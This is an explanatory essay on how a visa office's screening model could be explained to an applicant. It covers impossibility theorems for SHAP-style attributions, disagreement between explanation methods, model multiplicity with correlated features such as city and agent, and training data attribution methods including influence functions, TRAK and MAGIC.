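Suppose the office sends X the fourth row of the table. X reads that the previous refusal contributed 19.5 points and subtracts them from 70. That leaves 50.5, which is still above the threshold, so X concludes that the refusal isn't worth disputing. But without the refusal, Model 1 gives X only 40, and X would not be flagged. The second row would mislead X even more if read this way, because the refusal's share there is zero.

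Calculating the shares more accurately would not help X. A neighbouring office might use a model that gives 10 points to applicants with neither feature, 45 to those with only a refusal, 55 to those who only live in city C and 70 to those with both. Compared with an applicant who has neither feature, X gets the same shares from this model as from Model 1, 25 for the refusal and 35 for the city. Under the neighbouring office's model, though, X would still score 55 without the refusal and remain flagged. The two offices could send X identical explanations, and X could not tell from them whether the refusal decided the outcome.

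Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the person's score minus the average score in the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = s(x) - \mathbb{E}[s(X)]$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, $s(x) = \sum_j s_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the share it would get if $s_j$ were the whole model. Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models.

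The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value and that the baseline includes some cases outside the range the person is asking about. It also assumes that the model comes from a family rich enough to allow the behaviour in question near the person and straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size easily meet this last condition.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see in a model that uses only one feature, savings. Suppose an applicant has £5,000 and wants to know whether having a little more would raise or lower the score. By completeness, the share of savings is the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose also that the score falls as savings rise from £4,000 to £6,000. Because the theorem sets no limits on scores, someone building the model can give the applicant's share any value by changing the scores of people outside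 that range, which changes the average. They can do the same with a model whose score rises between £4,000 and £6,000, so savings can have the same share in two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features.

To state the consequence, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees only the shares and has to say which of two behaviours the model has. Specificity is the user's lowest chance of being right over all the models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all those with the second. The theorem says that for any way of reading the shares:

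$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the shares and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already meets this limit. The same limit applies whether the question is about the direction of a feature's effect or about whether the feature has any effect nearby. People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

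Bilodeau and colleagues use a calculation and an experiment to answer the objection that this is a worst case and that models trained on real data might behave better. The calculation takes a family of simple curves, $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. For suitable baselines, a complete and linear method gives the wrong sign for the slope at least a quarter of the time.

They used eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (one on credit approval) and three of images. On each dataset they trained ten neural networks with different random seeds but similar accuracy, and computed attributions for 20 test cases per network. To find the true answers, they shifted one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and measured how the output changed. One task was to tell whether raising a feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and the other was to tell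 whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline with all features set to zero generally worked worse than one with all features at their minimum values.

Simpler methods sometimes did much better. On some of the tabular datasets, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case) clearly beat guessing, though on images they were no better than the rest. Both tasks concern small changes, which favours methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case. That seems a fair test for someone who wants to know what slightly more savings would do, but it is less informative for someone considering a move to another city, which is never a small change.

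### What the theorem leaves standing

The shares remain correct as a division of the score. Under the rule used in the fourth row, X's 48.5 points above the average split into 19.5 and 29, and the theorem doesn't contradict this. But the shares don't justify a claim about what would happen if something changed.

Even that step is safe for a linear model. A feature's interventional share is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average, so anyone who knows those two values can divide the share by the difference to recover the coefficient, which describes how the model responds to any change in the feature. The theorem doesn't cover Model 1 either, because a feature with only two values has no neighbourhood, although the example of the neighbouring office shows that the shares can mislead there too. The theorem also doesn't cover conditional SHAP, for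 which Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result that would need a different proof.

They also prove that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly on altered cases. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, affect a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% effect from a 5% change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can do this quickly if the office allows the queries.

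Later papers sometimes overstate the theorem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), which is about rankings that flip after retraining, calls it a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both properties.

Günther and colleagues find a related limit when they ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the score. They call an explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of models that could have produced the result, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, at least when the features are continuous. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average and on its scores for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the person, and a deep enough tree can produce any scores for other cases. SHAP becomes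 informative if the reader knows the tree's maximum depth. No agency uses a tree of unlimited depth, so an agency that explains its tree with SHAP should also publish the maximum depth, which is easy to do.

### When the methods disagree

Most offices would skip such details and install a package, perhaps with a second one as a check. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. By disagreement they meant that the methods put different features at the top, ordered them differently, or differed on whether a feature counted for or against the person. They expected the numbers themselves to differ because the methods use different scales. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal in which one method showed bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting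 in the applicant's favor.

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between six methods. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The disagreement was generally worse on a credit dataset with 20 features, and worse still on news texts, where most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. However, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions of an image mattered.

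Part of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures how strongly the model would react to a small change. The second also takes into account how far the feature is from a baseline. If the baseline is the average income, the second pair may give income a tiny share for a person with an average income, even when the model is very sensitive to income. More generally, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that any method that is complete, linear and gives nothing to unused features produces results close to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, as long as the model doesn't curve much and the method reacts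 only moderately to small changes in the model.

So two methods can disagree without either being wrong, but the user has to know what each one measures. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations of the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was offered, and the gradient times the feature's value only 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and almost a third were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying in an office that screens people, because if the model relies on something absurd or improper, the explanation that reveals it will look less plausible than one that doesn't.

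Fourteen of the participants had run into such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules for choosing, such as ease of use or good documentation, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. These 12 of 14 people make up the paper's often-quoted 86% who choose arbitrarily or don't know what to do. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

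An accurate model doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared LIME, SHAP and a method that removes features one by one, across 32 datasets. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on how complex the dataset was and how its features were distributed. A visa office therefore can't assume that a method that performed well on credit data will perform well on its own files.

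*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This would spare an office some of the embarrassment of giving conflicting explanations, and it may also improve the explanations if it makes the model smoother. But agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear, so the theorem applies to them even when they agree.

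### Other axioms and better labels

Some researchers have responded by changing the axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and drop the requirement that the shares add up to a fixed total. They start with simple models that output 1 inside a box of feature values and 0 outside it, and choose the shares for those. They then build every other model as a sum of such boxes. Different choices for the boxes lead to different existing methods. The choice is still arbitrary, but this approach makes it easy to see.

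*ESENSC* (2026) stays much closer to SHAP. It presents a method that takes far less computing and shows that SHAP satisfies all but one of the new method's axioms. The exception, "information parsimony", apparently restricts how many combinations of features a method may use. The reduction in computing could be considerable for a model with hundreds of inputs. But the new method is also complete, so its shares must add up to the same total, and someone still has to decide what the score is when a feature is absent.

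Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Under the checklist, the visa office would replace "the main reason was your city" with something like, "Your score was 48.5 points above the average of our 1,000 past applicants. Filling in absent facts independently of one another, we attribute 29 of those points to your city, 19.5 to your previous refusal and none to your agent." X could check that against the fourth row of the table. X would still have to ask the office to rerun the file without the refusal to find out whether correcting it would lift the flag.

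## Checking whether an equally accurate model would give another reason

Everything the office could tell X so far describes Model 1, but the same 1,000 files would also have supported Model 2, which uses the previous refusal and the agent and ignores the city. Everyone in city C used agent A and nobody else did, so replacing city with agent produces the same four groups of files with the same refusal rates. Both models give every old case the same score, so no accuracy test on those cases can distinguish them.

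Both models give X a score of 70 and flag X, but for different reasons. The same attribution rule gives 29 points to X's city and none to the agent under Model 1, and the reverse under Model 2. X would have avoided the flag from Model 1 by living in another city, and the flag from Model 2 by having a different agent.

For some people, the decision itself depends on which model is used. Applicant Y has a previous refusal and lives in city C, but applied without agent A.

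| Applicant with a previous refusal | Model 1 | Model 2 | Old files with this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| City C, agent A (X) | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| City C, no agent A (Y) | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Another city, agent A | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Another city, no agent A | 30 | 30 | 200 |

Model 1 flags Y and Model 2 doesn't. The training records can't be used to tell which is right, because none describes a person like Y. A third model could give Y a score of 50 or 5 and still match the other two on all 1,000 old cases. The office would need new evidence, which it could get, for instance, by having officers decide a few dozen applications like Y's without seeing any flag, then counting the refusals.

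The existence of several models that are equally accurate but rely on different features is called model multiplicity. The statistician Leo Breiman named it the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) recalls his example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data and reach different conclusions about how nature works. For Breiman this was a reason not to explain a single model in order to learn about the process behind the data, as *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes. The usual definition collects all the models that come close to the best one:

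$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, h : L(h) \le L(h^{*}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

$L(h)$ is the error of model $h$ on the data, $h^{*}$ is the model with the lowest error, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error somebody is willing to accept. An office deploys one model from the set of models with error at most $L(h^{*}) + \varepsilon$. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation therefore describes one arbitrary member of that set.

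### How training picks between correlated features

City and agent overlap perfectly in the old files, which is rare. But even when features are only collinear, meaning so strongly correlated that one largely predicts the other, training can select either one almost arbitrarily. In a decision tree, "City C?" and "agent A?" would separate refusals from approvals equally well, so the order of the columns may determine which question the software uses.

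Early choices matter more in gradient boosting, a common method that adds small trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, whichever the software uses first explains most of what they have in common, leaving little for the other to correct. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) investigates this as a cause of unstable attributions. In an idealised version, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the first feature ends up $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the other, where $\rho$ is their correlation, or 5.3 times at a correlation of 0.9. In their tests at that correlation, the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

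### Deleting the city column

Suppose most people in city C belong to one ethnic minority, somebody objects, and the office deletes the city column and retrains to get Model 2. The office can now truthfully say that its model doesn't use the city, yet all 200 old applicants from city C get exactly the same scores as before. The agent has become a proxy for the city, meaning a feature that carries information about it.

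Deleting the city helps Y, who lives in city C but didn't use agent A. It also exposes people from other cities who did use the agent to being flagged. To remove the city's effect on the old cases, the office would have to delete the agent as well, leaving only whether an applicant had been refused before. X would then score 38, because officers refused 95 of the 250 past applicants with a previous refusal, and nobody would reach the threshold of 50. The flags would disagree with the officers' decisions in 215 of the 1,000 old cases instead of 195. The office would be discarding a useful warning if officers refused these people because agent A forged documents. If they were refused because a manager was prejudiced against the city, the office would only stop copying that prejudice.

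Real proxies are usually partial, so deleting a field tends to change the results. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier work on applicant rankings at a selective American university. Removing race data made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit, and made outcomes more arbitrary for most applicants. An office that deletes a sensitive field therefore has to measure what happened to the scores, because the deletion alone is not evidence that the field's effect is gone.

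### Faithful, stable and complete

When features are collinear, the office can't rule out two different reasons by finding a better way to rank the features. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model gives the first more importance. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce. It is complete if it decides every pair, with no ties. This differs from the other sense of "complete", that a person's shares add up to the score.

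The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model that gives the first more importance and another that gives the second more. The city and the agent can illustrate the proof. A complete ranking must put one above the other, say the city above the agent. If the ranking is stable, that order stays the same for Model 2. But Model 2 doesn't use the city at all, so a faithful ranking must put the agent above the city. Starting with the agent above the city leads to the same contradiction with Model 1.

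With a proof this short, nearly everything depends on how often the assumption holds. If two features are interchangeable in the data and a randomised training procedure treats them alike, each order comes up half the time. Otherwise the chance that a training run produces the less common order is roughly:

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{|\mu|}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average gap in importance between the two features over many runs, $\sigma$ is how much the gap varies from run to run, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that the features swap places is 50% when the average gap is zero and about 2% when it is twice $\sigma$. Correlated features therefore swap often only if they are also similarly important. On a breast cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places 48% of the time. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped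 only 2% of the time because one feature was much more important than the other.

Caraker and colleagues tested how common the problem is by training 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed (the number that starts the software's random choices). They called a dataset unstable if at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in the less common order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

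The survey presents 68% as an underestimate, because comparing 20 models will miss many pairs that are just over the threshold for instability. But a dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair, and a large dataset may have hundreds of correlated pairs, some of which will cross the threshold by chance. The unstable pair may also rank too low to affect the reasons an applicant is given. The survey therefore shows that unstable pairs are common, but not how many people would get a different reason.

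Reasons matter most directly in lending, because American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal ones. Caraker and colleagues describe a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income. With one random seed, SHAP ranks income first, and the rejection letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason. With another, it ranks the debt ratio first, and the letter gives excessive debt. They say that this can be a coin flip, but the example is an illustration, and they found less instability in their own data. In a synthetic test where the two features had a correlation of 0.99, their ranks swapped 8% of the time. In data on 32,581 real loans from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, and none had an unstable ranking.

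The main reason for rejection varied much more between models in a simulation with more overlapping features. The simulation gave 25 models five related kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants got a different main reason depending on the model. Visa files that record a person's wealth through savings, salary and property might produce results closer to this simulation than to the Lending Club data.

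The theorem also affects audits. Caraker and colleagues conclude that if a proxy and a harmless feature are collinear and about equally important, an audit that uses SHAP on one model will flag the proxy half the time. This holds for audits of a training procedure. But an auditor who finds that Model 1 uses the city has still learned something true about the model the office uses on people.

### Averaging over many models

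Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness as a remedy. Their method, DASH, trains many models independently, computes SHAP values for each and averages them. This changes the explanation but not the deployed model. For features that are truly interchangeable, the average approaches a tie. If half the visa office's training runs produced Model 1 and half Model 2, X's averaged shares would be 19.5 points for the refusal and 14.5 each for the city and the agent. The conditional version of SHAP, which infers absent features from known ones, gives almost the same shares (20.5, 14 and 14) from either model alone, because it uses only combinations that occur in the old files, for which the two models give identical outputs.

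Averaging across models can make rankings far more repeatable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that averaging raised a stability score from 0.339 to 0.925 on the breast cancer data, but only from 0.97 to 0.98 on California house prices, where the score was already high. The office needs about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\mu^2$ models to get the order of two features wrong no more than 5% of the time. For the two size measurements in the cancer data, that is about 120 models. With 25, the two measurements still swapped places 30% of the time.

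The office gives up a description of the model that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues measure the loss as $\log_2(m!)$ bits for a group of $m$ interchangeable features, which is one bit for two features. They consider this a small loss because the bit would probably change if the office retrained the model. But the bit records whether the model used the city or the agent, which is what X asked. An averaged explanation would tell X that the agent counted for 14.5 points, although Model 1 never used it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes official American guidance that the reasons disclosed in credit decisions must "relate only to those factors actually scored". A reason taken from models the lender never used fits badly with that requirement.

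*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) takes the opposite view to averaging, arguing that if two models predict alike through different mechanisms, a good explanation should show the difference. This seems right for a person who wants to contest a decision. Averages are better suited to someone asking what the old files show about applicants in general. The office could also tell X both that its model used the city and that an equally accurate one would have used the agent. Similarly, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving people who are debugging a deployed model that model's own SHAP values, with a warning about instability.

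### Retraining, comparing and counting

An office can only add such a sentence if it has looked for the other models. The check goes roughly like this:

1. Set aside a fixed group of files for testing, and decide how much accuracy a rival model may lose and still count as equal. In the cancer data, using different test files for each model raised the number of unstable pairs from 102 to 162 out of 435, which exaggerates the problem.
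2. Train at least five rivals, and preferably 25. Vary the sample of old records and the available columns as well as the seed, because some software makes no random choices and returns the same model for every seed.
3. Compare the reasons. For two correlated features, take the average difference in importance across the rivals and divide it by its standard error. If the result is below 1.96, report the two as tied or train more models.
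4. Count the people whose decision changes. If $r$ out of $K$ models flag a person, the share of pairs of models that agree about that person is $1 - \frac{r(K-r)}{K(K-1)/2}$. With 25 models of which five flag the person, it is 67%.

The last step would mislead the visa office. Models 1 and 2 agree on all 1,000 old files, so a count on those files, or on new ones where city and agent still go together, would find no changed decisions. Y appears only if the office adds test files that break this correlation. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found the same problem in programs that choose a series of actions: some relied on different features but behaved identically until conditions changed.

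This check requires the training records and the software that built the model. X could learn a good deal by running altered copies of one file through the model, if the office allowed it, but neither X nor X's lawyer can retrain the model.

### How many decisions change

Recent measurements on real cases suggest that similarly accurate models differ more in their reasons than in their decisions. RisCanvi is a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to rate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternatives to it from records of past releases, all simple points systems with similar accuracy, and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions, although the points they gave to individual features differed widely.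 By the paper's formula, two models picked from 78 that are each wrong a third of the time could agree on as little as 55% of predictions.

All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. For the other 30% or so, the prediction depended on the choice of model, so the 91% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. Most of these people were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo also required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's predicted risk and that error rates be similar across groups. They suspect that these constraints made the models more alike than those in earlier studies.

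Lee and colleagues built two admissions models with the same features and method, but trained one on a single year of applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate, yet they put 73.2% of 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. When the two scores differed, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

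That is reassuring about experienced officers who read the whole file, though the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Only about 4% of the applicants shown with the lower score got in, and the margin of error allows for an increase of roughly a quarter over that rate. The university never used the score to route or reject anyone, whereas a visa office that does triage uses it for that purpose. In Croydon, the rating affected how much time an officer had for the file.

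### Whether a decision that depends on a seed is arbitrary

Y might reasonably feel wronged on learning that a tie between two columns decided the flag. In 2022 Black, Raghavan and Barocas called this a "crisis of justifiability", a phrase that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts. If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, accuracy can't be the lender's reason for using the first. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites a related argument that machine learning differs from a written rule because one program produces a distribution of outcomes.

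Creel and Hellman, writing mainly about employers and lenders in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, deny that arbitrariness is wrong in itself, except in special circumstances. A model follows rules, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of lacking them. The most plausible complaint is that a lender chose a model poorly suited to its own aims, but they see no reason why a lender would owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. Nor does chance always make a procedure unfair, since many people regard lotteries as a prime example of fairness. They are troubled when the same model, or several similar ones, makes decisions across a whole sector, because this can shut the same person out everywhere, and an arbitrary model offers nothing to justify that harm.

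Their argument works better for a single bank than for a visa office. A rejected borrower can try another bank, but nobody else issues visas for the country Y wants to visit, and Model 1 will flag Y every time until the office replaces it. A lottery would at least give Y a fresh chance with each application. A public body may also have duties that a private lender lacks, such as treating like cases alike, and these could be among the special circumstances that Creel and Hellman allow for. But Y's chances have always depended partly on which officer picked up the file, so luck would still affect the decision without the model.

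Offices can reduce the seed's influence without settling the philosophical question. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a paper about medicine, recommends using several models together and leaving a case to a human when they disagree. This suits triage poorly, because a closer look by an officer is the burden Y wants to avoid. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the accurate models produces, in the spirit of resolving doubt in favour of the accused. In their test, this raised accuracy from 64.6% for the ordinary points systems to 71.2%, mainly because most people don't reoffend. It also missed 31% of the people who did reoffend, compared with 17% for the points systems.

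Under the lowest-score rule, the visa office would not flag Y, who gets 30 from Model 2, and it could still name the one model that produced each score. It would flag X, who gets 70 from both models. X's flag never depended on the seed, but because the models tie, the office would still have to choose whether to tell X about the city, the agent or both.

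## Tracing a learned pattern back to training records

Models 1 and 2 both learned X's score of 70 from the same 50 old files, 35 of which ended in refusal. To find out how those files produced the score, an investigator has to leave some of them out, retrain the model and see how the score changes.

Training data attribution means measuring or estimating that effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define the influence of a training record as the output of the model trained on everything, minus the output of the model trained without that record:

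$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) = m\big(\theta^*(D)\big) - m\big(\theta^*(D \setminus z_k)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the full set of records, $z_k$ is the record left out, $\theta^*$ is the model that training produces, and $m$ is the output the investigator cares about, such as X's score. A positive value means including the record raised the score. To measure the influence of a group of records, the investigator leaves them all out at once.

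### One officer's 25 refusals

Retraining Model 1 only means counting again. The 950 files outside X's group have no influence on X's score. Removing one refusal from the group leaves 34 refusals in 49 cases and lowers the score by only about 0.6 points, to 69.4. Removing an approval raises the score by 1.4 points, a larger change because approvals are rarer in this group. If the office ranked the group's 50 files by the size of their influence, all 15 approvals would come first, although X wants to know about the refusals. If the office traced the flag instead of the score, every record would have zero influence, because no single removal brings X's score below 50.

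Now suppose the case files show that one officer decided 25 of the 50 applications and refused them all, while colleagues refused 10 of the other 25.

| Records left out | Refusals remaining | X's score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 50 | 70 | Yes |
| One refusal | 34 of 49 | 69.4 | Yes |
| One approval | 35 of 49 | 71.4 | Yes |
| The officer's 25 cases | 10 of 25 | 40 | No |
| The colleagues' 25 cases | 25 of 25 | 100 | Yes |

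Adding up the 25 single-record effects predicts that the score will fall by about 15 points, to 55, which would leave X flagged. Removing the 25 records together lowers the score by 30 points, and X is no longer flagged. The sum is too small because each removal shrinks the group, so each remaining record counts for more. Removing $m$ refusals lowers the score by $30m/(50-m)$ points, so the first removal lowers it by 0.6 points and the twenty-fifth by 2.3.

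Removing the officer's cases as a group also changes what the model relies on. Applicants from city C without a previous refusal score 40, and X also scores 40 once those cases are removed. The 30 points that Model 1 adds for X's previous refusal therefore came entirely from that one officer's decisions.

Better arithmetic would still not identify the officer, because the officer's 25 refusals and the colleagues' 10 have the same features and the same label, and so exactly the same influence. Leaving out any 25 of the 35 refusals would bring X down to 40. Somebody has to suspect that the officer mattered, look up who decided each case, and compare the result with a sensible benchmark. One benchmark is to leave out 25 of the 50 files at random. X's score then averages 70 and typically differs from that by 6 or 7 points. A random draw would consist entirely of refusals only about once in 690,000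 tries, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference between this officer and the others.

### Estimating influence without retraining

Leave-one-out retraining applies the definition directly by removing each record in turn and training a new model without it. If a neural network takes an hour to train on 50,000 records, doing this for every record would take nearly six years on one machine, and it still wouldn't measure the effect of removing several records together. The other methods try to predict the results of retraining.

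Influence functions, the best-known of these methods, come from robust statistics. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, trace their revival in deep learning to a 2017 paper by Koh and Liang. The method asks how the trained parameters would shift if one record counted slightly less, and extrapolates from there to removing it:

$$\hat{\theta}_{-z} - \hat{\theta} \approx \frac{1}{n}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat{\theta})$$

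The loss $L(z, \hat{\theta})$ measures the model's error on record $z$, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how that error changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average loss over all $n$ records curves around the trained parameters. Where the curve is shallow, a small push from one record moves the parameters a long way. The estimated change in X's score is this shift in the parameters multiplied by the score's sensitivity to each parameter.

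Model 1 has one parameter for each group. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for a refusal in X's group is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The curvature is 0.05, because 50 of the 1,000 records affect this parameter. The estimated change from removing one such record is −0.3 / (1,000 × 0.05) = −0.006, a fall of 0.6 points; the true fall is 0.61. For the officer's 25 records together, the formula estimates a fall of 15 points when the true fall is 30, because it treats the effect of each removal as independent of the others.

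Zhu and Cangelosi, like most researchers in this field, trace the loss on a test case back to training records. A record is "harmful" if giving it more weight increases the error. Calculating the loss requires a correct label for the case, which X does not have yet. And because the labels are officers' decisions, a "helpful" record would only bring the model closer to what an officer would do. An office explaining a flag should therefore trace the model's score instead of the loss.

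The usual derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single minimum that training always finds. Model 1 satisfies this, as does regularised logistic regression. A neural network's loss has many local minima, training may stop before reaching one, and $H$ may have no inverse. Practitioners work around the missing inverse by adding a small constant to $H$ or using a better-behaved approximation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that the method does not need convexity, because the formula still describes how an isolated local minimum would move.

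Training adjusts the parameters in thousands of small steps, each using a batch of records. Unrolled differentiation calculates how giving one record slightly less weight would have changed each step, and carries the difference forward to the finished model. It tends to be more accurate than influence functions but takes more computation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, after long enough training, the two methods agree except in directions where the loss is flat.

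Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the same kind of derivative exactly by working backwards through the training run from the output for one case, which gives the effect of every record at once. This takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, or about 15 minutes on a single processor for their image classifier. Each new case takes the same amount of computation again, so the method suits a disputed decision better than a routine letter to every applicant. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in a record's weight have roughly proportional effects. An ordinary decision tree doesn't meet this condition, because a tiny change in weight can replace one of its questions with another.

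TRAK takes more shortcuts to handle many cases with less computation. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained parameters, compresses each record's gradient by random projection, and then applies an existing formula for leaving one record out of a linear model. In practice, it averages the results over several trained networks. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses each of these steps. The leave-one-out formula adds little error, but the linear approximation and the compression can introduce errors as large as the influence itself. TRAK therefore doesn't preserve the exact ranking of records, but it does separate strongly influential records from weakly influential ones.

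Tong and colleagues prove their main results for models with fewer parameters than training records, which excludes most large networks but includes many screening models. They contrast a strongly influential record that is identical to the case being explained with a weakly influential one that is unrelated to it. In the visa office, that distinction would separate the 50 files like X's from the other 950, but a clerk could also do this by sorting the table.

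### Checking the estimates against retraining

Early checks on neural networks were discouraging. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ranked training records by estimated influence and compared the ranking with the results of retraining. On Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.508 without it. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried. For one small network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, so a good average would not guarantee an accurate ranking for X.

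The ImageNet result may be due as much to retraining as to influence functions. When Basu and colleagues continued training with every photograph still in the data, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing one photograph in a million. Randomness can't explain the Iris result, though, because those networks used all the training records at every step and retraining started from the finished parameters. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, and the formula's estimates were far from the true changes.

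Basu and colleagues suggested testing groups of records on large datasets, and the standard test now does that. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, describe it as follows. The tester draws many random subsets $S$ of the training records, often containing half of them, and retrains the model on each. For a test case $q$, $F_q(S)$ is the average output of models trained on that subset, and $G_q(S)$ is the output that the attribution method predicted. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over $Q$ test cases:

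$$\mathrm{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q} \sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathrm{corr}_S\big(\mathrm{rank}\,G_q(S),\ \mathrm{rank}\,F_q(S)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one.

On this test, MAGIC scored 0.96 when a random 1% of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs) was left out, while earlier methods scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model, it scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. Across the three settings Ilyas and Engstrom tried, MAGIC scored near 1.0 for small removals, while TRAK and EK-FAC, a fast version of influence functions, stayed below 0.4. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, because the test used one particular training run and the earlier methods are designed to predict the average of many. MAGIC's score declined as the removals grew to 20% of the data, because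 it relies on a derivative, which is accurate only for small changes.

A high score would not have prevented the visa office's mistake about the officer. The officer's 25 cases are 2.5% of the training records but half of X's group, while a random 2.5% would include one or two files from that group. The first-order formula would predict Model 1 almost perfectly on random removals of that size, but it would still get the officer's effect wrong by a factor of two. MAGIC also relies on a first-order estimate, so it would make the same error.

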